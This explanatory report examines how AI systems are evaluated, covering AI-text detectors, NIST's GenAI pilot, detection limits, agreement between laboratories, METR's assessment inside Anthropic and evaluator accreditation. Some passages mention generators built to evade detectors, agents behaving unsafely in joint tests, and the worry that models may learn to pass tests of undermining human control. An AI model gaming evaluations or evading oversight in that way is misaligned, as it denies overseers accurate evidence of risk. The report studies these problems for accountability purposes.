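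A result such as "98% AI-generated" has the same problem. Schnell lists several things the number could mean, including the share of sentences that look AI-written, a rank within some reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a probability. Even a true probability would depend on an assumed share of AI essays, so a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts would overstate the probability in a class where few students use AI.

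### NIST's pilot study

NIST tested generators and detectors against each other in a pilot that began in April 2024 and accepted its last entries in January 2025. Six teams built generators and 11 built detectors, and four of these teams built both. The generators had to summarise about 25 news articles on a topic in at most 250 words and make the summary pass for human writing. For comparison, four people summarised the articles on each topic. The detectors saw only the summaries and gave each one a score from 0 to 1.

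In the first round, NIST supplied the AI summaries itself, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The teams' own summaries came in later, and teams could revise their systems between rounds. Lee and Iyer (2025), in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, give the detectors' win rates:

| Round | Detector teams | Human summaries | AI summaries | Contests won by detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 40 | 64 | 52% |
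| 2 | 8 | 100 | 430 | 56% |
| 3 | 6, plus a NIST baseline | 180 | 1,503 | 76% |

A detector entry won against a generator entry if its AUC was above 0.5 and its Brier score on the AI summaries was below 0.25. This standard is low because it doesn't directly account for how the detector scores human writing. A program that gave every summary a random score between 0.9 and 1 would win about half its contests while labeling every human-written summary as AI-generated.

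Iyer and colleagues read the rising AUC scores as a sign that detectors improved. They may be right, but other changes could also have raised the win rate. Five of the 11 detector teams had left by the third round, and each test set included the summaries from the previous round. One team also made 92 of the 161 detector entries in the last round, so the 76% mostly reflects that team's results.

The gap between good and bad detectors was much larger than the change between rounds. In the first round, AUC ranged from about 0.4 to 1. The best entry, from an academic team, had an AUC of 0.996 on GPT-3.5 and 1.000 on GPT-4. Another entry from the same team gave practically every summary a score of zero, meaning certainly human, and so misclassified all the AI summaries.

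The generator teams' attempts to make their text look human worked on some detectors and failed on others. In the third round, detector entry 397 had an AUC of 0.997 against seven entries from one generator team. Against two other entries from the same team, its AUC was 0.497, no better than guessing, and it gave those AI summaries scores of almost exactly zero. Those two entries came from the generators' first round and the other seven from their second, so the team's later attempts were easier for this detector to spot. A different company's single detector entry had an AUC of at least 0.997 against 26 generator entries, including GPT-4.

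The strangest result was an AUC of 0.008, from a detector that almost always rated one generator's summaries as more human than summaries written by people. Reversing the detector's scores would have separated the two almost perfectly, so the generator's summaries were still distinguishable from human ones. NIST (2026) therefore values an AUC near 0.5 more than one near 0 in its plan for the next challenge.

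Some detectors in the pilot recognised AI news summaries of the GPT-4 era very well, but the pilot can't show that they are safe to use for making accusations. Even a detector with no false positives on all 180 human summaries could have a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.7%. If 5% of essays were AI-written, that rate would make about a quarter of the detector's flags wrong. The pilot also covered only one kind of writing. Lee and Iyer caution that the results don't automatically carry over to real applications, and report that some detector entries were not "real", including one that gave every summary a score of 1.

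### NIST's later rounds

NIST has since added challenges to the programme faster than it has published results. In March 2025, it opened an image challenge with one track for generators and another for detectors (Majurski, 2025, *NIST GenAI Challenge Announcement*). But in October 2026, NIST still listed only the 2024 text pilot under its results. It listed new challenges on text and image watermarks as under way, and others on images and audio as coming.

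The 2026 text challenge adds a third kind of team, "prompters", who write instructions that make the generators produce either accurate or misleading text. Detectors have to judge who wrote each text and predict what share of the public would believe its main message. The misleading texts can help train detectors to recognise such stories, according to NIST's *GenAI* page. For a campaign of false claims, believability may matter more than authorship.

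NIST will run the submitted systems itself on hidden data, as in its AI Technology Evaluation. In the pilot, the teams received the summaries and sent back scores. NIST originally planned to end the main phases in October, but later moved the trial run to September and October and left the main phases undated.

### Outside the laboratory

Independent tests of the tools universities use have been less encouraging than the pilot's best results. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, cites a 2023 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues in which none of 14 tools reached 80% accuracy. Garland also cites a 2026 evaluation for institutions that teach English learners, in which Hadra and colleagues judged current tools "unsuitable as authoritative arbiters of authorship".

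The drop in performance from laboratory to field is clearest for detectors of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. In 2025, Chandra and colleagues published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half its AUC is roughly guessing. Commercial detectors did better than open-source ones but worse than human forensic analysts. Both fakes and detectors have changed since, so these figures describe the size of the problem in 2024 rather than today's error rates.

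The best-known field result for text is out of date. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors also tended to make the same mistakes, so a second detector's agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. All seven flagged 18 of the original essays, but if their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about three at most.

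Newer results on non-native writers differ. Schnell reports that Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a US graduate admissions test. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. But Garland reports that Hadra and colleagues found higher false positive rates among learners of English. The two findings are compatible, because Jiang and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on one standardised kind of essay, while a general-purpose tool is used on writers and tasks that its makers never tested.

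The 61.3% is no longer a fair estimate for a current product, but a vendor's assurance is not enough to establish that the problem has gone. Garland recommends that universities measure false positive rates for each group of students. They could run the detector on essays from before 2022, when few students had access to models that could write them, and compare the rates. A separate test on recent AI-written essays would show how many the tool now catches.

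### Is reliable detection possible?

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text limits how well any detector can perform. TV is the largest possible gap between the probability that a human text belongs to a given set of texts and the probability that an AI text does. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when no text could come from both sources.

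A detector in effect picks out a set of texts to flag, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The ROC curve therefore has to stay below a line that starts at a height of TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area under that line gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If the university wanted at most 1% false positives, no program could catch more than 21% of AI essays. In the example with 10,000 essays, it would catch at most 105 of the 500 AI essays and wrongly accuse 95 students.

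The theorem doesn't establish how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues offer some evidence that it shrinks as models improve, and Garland cites their estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for 300-token passages from GPT-3 models. But TV need not be small. Developers train chat models to be helpful, which can give them a recognisable style, and the near-perfect scores in NIST's pilot would have been impossible with a TV as low as 0.2 for those summaries.

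Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to a single observation, and that more text restores detection. If TV is δ for one sample, the number of independent samples needed for an AUROC of ε grows at least in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1 / (1 − ε))

Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. Suppose the sources differ only in that 60% of AI letters and 40% of human ones contain a certain phrase, which makes TV 0.2. A detector that relies on the phrase is right about a single letter 60% of the time. If it instead gets several letters from one source and checks whether most contain the phrase, it is right 85% of the time with 25 letters and 98% of the time with 101.

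The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both results, which don't conflict. Which one matters depends on how much text the investigator has. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a social media account with a long history of posts, where their argument is strong. A longer essay can also help, but its sentences are not independent, so 100 sentences carry less information than 100 separate posts. Their argument also assumes that all the text comes from the same source, which would be false for a student who used AI for one essay out of ten.

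Garland adds a difficulty that would remain even if AI models stopped improving. Both results treat human writing as a single known source, but a university has thousands of writers and usually doesn't know how each of them writes. Suppose 10% of students write so much like an AI that TV is only 0.05 for them. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest work, so the false positive rate across the university is at least 7.5%. To keep the rate below 1% for every student, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays.

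Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula also works in reverse: if careful tests showed that a detector caught 80% of AI essays with an overall false positive rate of 1%, then at most 1.3% of students could write that much like an AI. Despite the low average rate, those students could still face a false accusation on most of their essays. This is a good argument against punishing anyone on a score alone, however accurate the detector is on average.

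### When a person and an AI both wrote it

All these error rates assume that each text has one true label. NIST's pilot left out people who use AI to rephrase or edit, although this is now a common way to write. The neighbour might have written the letter and had a model correct the grammar, dictated it in Portuguese for a model to translate, or asked a model for a draft and rewritten half of it. Whether the letter counts as "AI-generated" depends on whether the tax office cares about the words, the facts or any use of AI.

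Counting AI-polished text as human or as AI-written can greatly change a detector's measured error rates. Suppose people wrote 1,000 letters and used AI to polish 300 of them. A detector flags 40% of the polished letters (120) and 1% of the other 700 (7). If polished letters count as human, the false positive rate is 12.7%. If they count as AI-written, it is 1%, and the 120 flags become correct detections. The detector's output is the same in both cases, so testers have to define what counts as AI-written before they can count errors.

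A percentage such as "40% AI" is ambiguous because it could refer to words, sentences or ideas. If a student takes an entire argument from a model but rewrites every sentence, the essay may have a low share of AI words. The share may be high if the student uses a model to translate an original argument. Rules about what help students may use and records of how they worked suit these cases better. A university could keep drafts or ask students to explain their essays aloud. Schnell similarly notes that the interrogator in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game could ask further questions, whereas a detector has only a finished text.

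The tax office can ask further questions too, for example by phoning the neighbour or asking the carpenter for a plumber's bill.

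## Making results comparable between laboratories and fit for decisions

Suppose the tax office pays two outside laboratories to test Rook on newly written tax cases. Laboratory A reports a score of 62%, with a 95% margin of error of 4 points, and laboratory B reports 71%, with a margin of 5 points. The office needs to know whether the gap is due to chance or to a difference in how the laboratories ran the test.

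Laboratories in older fields answer this by dividing the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

(71 − 62) / √(4² + 5²) = 9 / 6.4 ≈ 1.4

A value above 1 usually counts as disagreement. If both laboratories had measured the same thing and stated their margins correctly, chance alone would produce a value of at least 1.4 about once in 170 comparisons. The laboratories therefore probably differed in some respect, such as the prompt, token budget, grader or version of Rook they used.

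The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. If both laboratories used the same cases, an unusually easy set would have raised both scores, so the easy cases can't explain the gap. Suppose this shared effect accounts for 3 points of each margin. Removing it leaves a combined uncertainty of √(7 + 16) = 4.8 points, and the result rises to 1.9. A laboratory can also pass by claiming too wide a margin. If B had claimed 15 points, the result would have been only 0.6, so whoever runs the comparison should check that the margins are reasonable.

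The laboratories can then look for the cause by swapping one part of the test at a time. This is easier for them than for chemists, who can't send each other an exact copy of an experiment. Suppose B's grader marks A's saved answers and accepts 66% of them, where A's grader accepted 62%. A then reruns the cases with B's larger token budget, and B's grader accepts 70%. The remaining difference of one percentage point could easily be chance.

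### How older fields make laboratories agree

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water has three main ways to check that its results match other people's:

- Reference materials: it buys water with a certified lead content, say 10 micrograms per litre. If its instrument reads 11, it can fix the fault before it tests anybody's tap.
- Interlaboratory comparison: an organiser divides one batch of water among 30 laboratories, which measure it without seeing one another's results. This shows how much results vary between laboratories as well as within each one.
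- Accreditation: an outside body inspects the laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records. The international standard for this, ISO/IEC 17025, also expects laboratories to check their results against others' where they can. Accreditation covers particular kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited for lead may not be accredited for pesticides.

National measurement institutes have long experience of this work. The UK's Centre for AI Measurement is part of one such institute, the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards.

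### Joint tests by governments

The closest AI has to interlaboratory comparison is a series of exercises by a network of government institutes, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when the exercises began. The first, in 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts that were not in a given text, and on several languages. The network ran the model on two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and its members recorded settings such as maximum answer length, compared their methods and debugged the code together. The published lessons are about how to run joint tests rather than about the model.

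Ten countries took part in the later exercises, according to Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*. The second tested models in different languages, and the third tested agents. In the third, agents behaved safely in at most about 57% of tests in any language with one model and 35% with the other. A few combinations of model and risk reached 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversations. AISI warns that the exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the drop is only a hint that agents are harder to make safe.

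Grading was the clearest source of disagreement in the third exercise. AI judges often disagreed with the human annotators, and AISI concluded that AI judges can't yet reliably replace people in assessing what an agent did. Scores in English were no better than in other languages in some cases and worse in others. But if a judge is stricter in one language than in another, a difference in scores may come from the judge rather than the agent.

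The British and American institutes have also evaluated models together. In November 2024 they published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had carried out before the model's release. A later joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models in hacking ability. Agreement between two governments makes a finding more credible, but a joint evaluation doesn't show how much their results would differ if they worked separately. To learn that, the institutes would have to test the same model without seeing each other's results and then publish both scores.

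### What could serve as a reference material

Laboratories can check their lead measurements against a bottle of certified water because its contents stay the same and somebody has established how much lead it contains. AI models usually lack both the stability and the established value. A company can update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. If one laboratory tested a model in March and another tested it in September, they may have tested different versions, and nobody can repeat the first test once the March version is no longer available.

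An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, solves the first problem because every laboratory can keep a copy and check with a hash that it is identical. Suppose A and B test such a model and get 44% and 52%. This 8-point gap is close to the 9-point gap for Rook, which suggests that B's set-up generally gives higher scores. Subtracting it from Rook's gap leaves a difference of 1 point between the laboratories. But if the margins are the same as before, this corrected difference has a margin of about 9 points, so the laboratories would need many more cases or runs to make the correction useful.

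The correction also assumes that B's set-up helps every model equally. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so an old reference model may understate how much a set-up helps a new one. The reference model will also eventually be too weak to solve anything in a hard test, and scores of zero at both laboratories give little information about how their set-ups differ.

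Some parts of a test allow a stronger check. Experts can mark a fixed set of transcripts, which laboratories then use to check their graders. An evaluator can also write a scripted agent that submits correct work on 120 of 200 tasks and wrong work on the rest. A laboratory that reports anything other than 60% has a fault in its environment or grader. The scripted agent is close to a certified weight, because its true score is known in advance. It can't show how well the laboratory elicits a model's capabilities, since a script performs the same with any prompt.

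### What published scores leave out

To compare results, a second laboratory needs to know how the first one ran its test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how often public reports provide that information. They reviewed 52 papers to work out what a report should contain, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They also built a tool that gathers results from existing databases, because few evaluators would fill in another form.

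An Evaluation Card traces each score to what was actually tested. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" turns out to be GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500, as reported by one particular source. The card also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, who reported the result, and differences between reports. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks:

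| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Recommended documentation available for the typical (median) benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Cases with several reporting organisations where scores differed by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% |

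The basic settings include the temperature, the prompt template and the limit on output length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none.

The tool may miss information outside its databases, so the documentation figures probably understate what is available. Hardly any results have a second source, so the last row covers a small and perhaps unusual group, and some of the differences may be due to chance. Even so, anyone comparing laboratories would usually find only one result, without enough detail to repeat the test.

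*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, makes openness the default, although publishing everything would cause problems of its own. At a minimum, evaluators should report what the test is for, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and any conflicts of interest.

The guidance advises holding back dangerous information in test questions, methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and test items that could end up in training data. What to share also depends on the audience. The public might get a description of how the evaluator wrote and checked a secret test, along with a few invented examples. A trusted government institute might get more, and the developer might get the details of a weakness in order to fix it.

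ISED suggests publishing part of a test and keeping the rest hidden as a check on contamination. It adds that the hidden part has to be large, because developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training. Hiding so much of the test makes it harder for another laboratory to repeat it.

The developer also has secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing has to protect the privacy of both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe an attempt at Google DeepMind to do this with cryptographically secure environments. Such methods could let a second laboratory run a secret test without reading it, but they don't help readers judge whether the questions are good.

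### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public benchmarks can't answer some questions, such as how much faster a company's models are improving because AI now does part of the research. To find out, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

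METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

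Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators write that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose both that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

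The access was still valuable. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Somebody who had read only the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

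METR found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey in its February report. METR also judged that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small.

### Access and independence

An evaluator with full access may still use a poor method, and a good evaluator may be unable to publish the evidence. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarizes this difficulty. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

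But some evidence is available only inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its agents, which no test of the model alone would reveal. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument about timing is sound.

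An evaluator's independence depends partly on its financial ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes expertise and independence among its requirements, and rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess. METR took no payment for its assessment but accepted free tokens. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

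The company's control over access is harder to overcome. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and an evaluator in that position may soften a report without being asked.

Letting developers choose their evaluators can bias results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five laboratories measure a dangerous ability, and their scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer publishes only the lowest score, that score will be almost 5 points too low on average.

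### Should governments accredit evaluators?

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federally overseen clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to AI developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees into the system, so an auditor's next contract would not depend on pleasing one client. The memo compares this arrangement with crash tests, drug approval and financial audits.

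The proposal's premise that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies and the vendors they select is overstated, since government institutes also test models. But assigning evaluators at random would prevent a developer from choosing the one likely to give the lowest score, and regular income might let evaluators invest in better tests. Voluntary participation is a weakness, because the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

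The main objection is that accreditation may come too soon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. An agent that did nothing could score 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench. If a law had required τ-bench in 2025, correcting the test might have required changing the law. ISED similarly warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming.

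This is a strong argument against writing particular benchmarks into law, but a weaker one against accrediting laboratories. Accreditors could require a laboratory to state its uncertainty, check its graders, keep its transcripts and take part in comparisons, whichever benchmark it used. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) sensibly suggests starting with preliminary guidelines and then moving to international standards, with national authorities accrediting evaluators. For tests of well-defined tasks, such as repairing software, accreditation could start soon. For tests of loss of control, accreditation could give the public more confidence than the tests deserve, because two accredited laboratories could agree and still measure the wrong thing.

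There is also disagreement about what to make public. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) wants standardised testing tools and safety benchmarks that anyone can inspect. Publishing current test items risks contamination, so a reasonable compromise would be to publish the software, scoring rules and retired items but keep the current items secret.

### When the law relies on a score

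The Federation of American Scientists lists the EU AI Act and recent laws in California, New York and Connecticut among the reasons evaluation is becoming central to AI governance. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American law on procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policy already provides a mandate for continuing evaluation. A public body such as the tax office could therefore make regular testing a condition of its contract with Rook's developer without waiting for a law about AI.

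The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most direct duty on test quality. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For laboratories A and B, reproducibility would mean that a second team following the same protocol should get a result within the combined uncertainty. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that involves. They report that evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time.

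A legal threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. If A's 62% and B's 71% came from a test of a dangerous ability, and the law required extra safeguards above 65%, A's interval (58% to 66%) would include the threshold, while B's (66% to 76%) would lie entirely above it.

| Rule | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards if the score is above 65% | No | Yes |
| Safeguards only if the whole interval is above 65% | No | Yes |
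| Safeguards unless the whole interval is below 65% | Yes | Yes |

Under the first two rules, the developer could avoid the safeguards by hiring A. The third rule prevents this here and gives developers a reason to pay for precise tests, because a wide interval counts against them. It would also impose safeguards on some models that don't need them. Lawmakers have to decide whether that is worse than leaving out safeguards that are needed, because laboratory tests can't answer that question.

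In the United States, pre-release testing has grown through agreements with companies. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In October, Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

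The government has kept most of the framework secret. Officials released 132 pages after the group Protect Democracy requested records and sued, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes this as a very partial disclosure. There are good reasons to hide questions about weapons or hacking, but much weaker reasons to hide the procedure, the cut-offs and the error rates. Without this information, a company can't tell whether a delay resulted from a dangerous model or a faulty test, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies alike.
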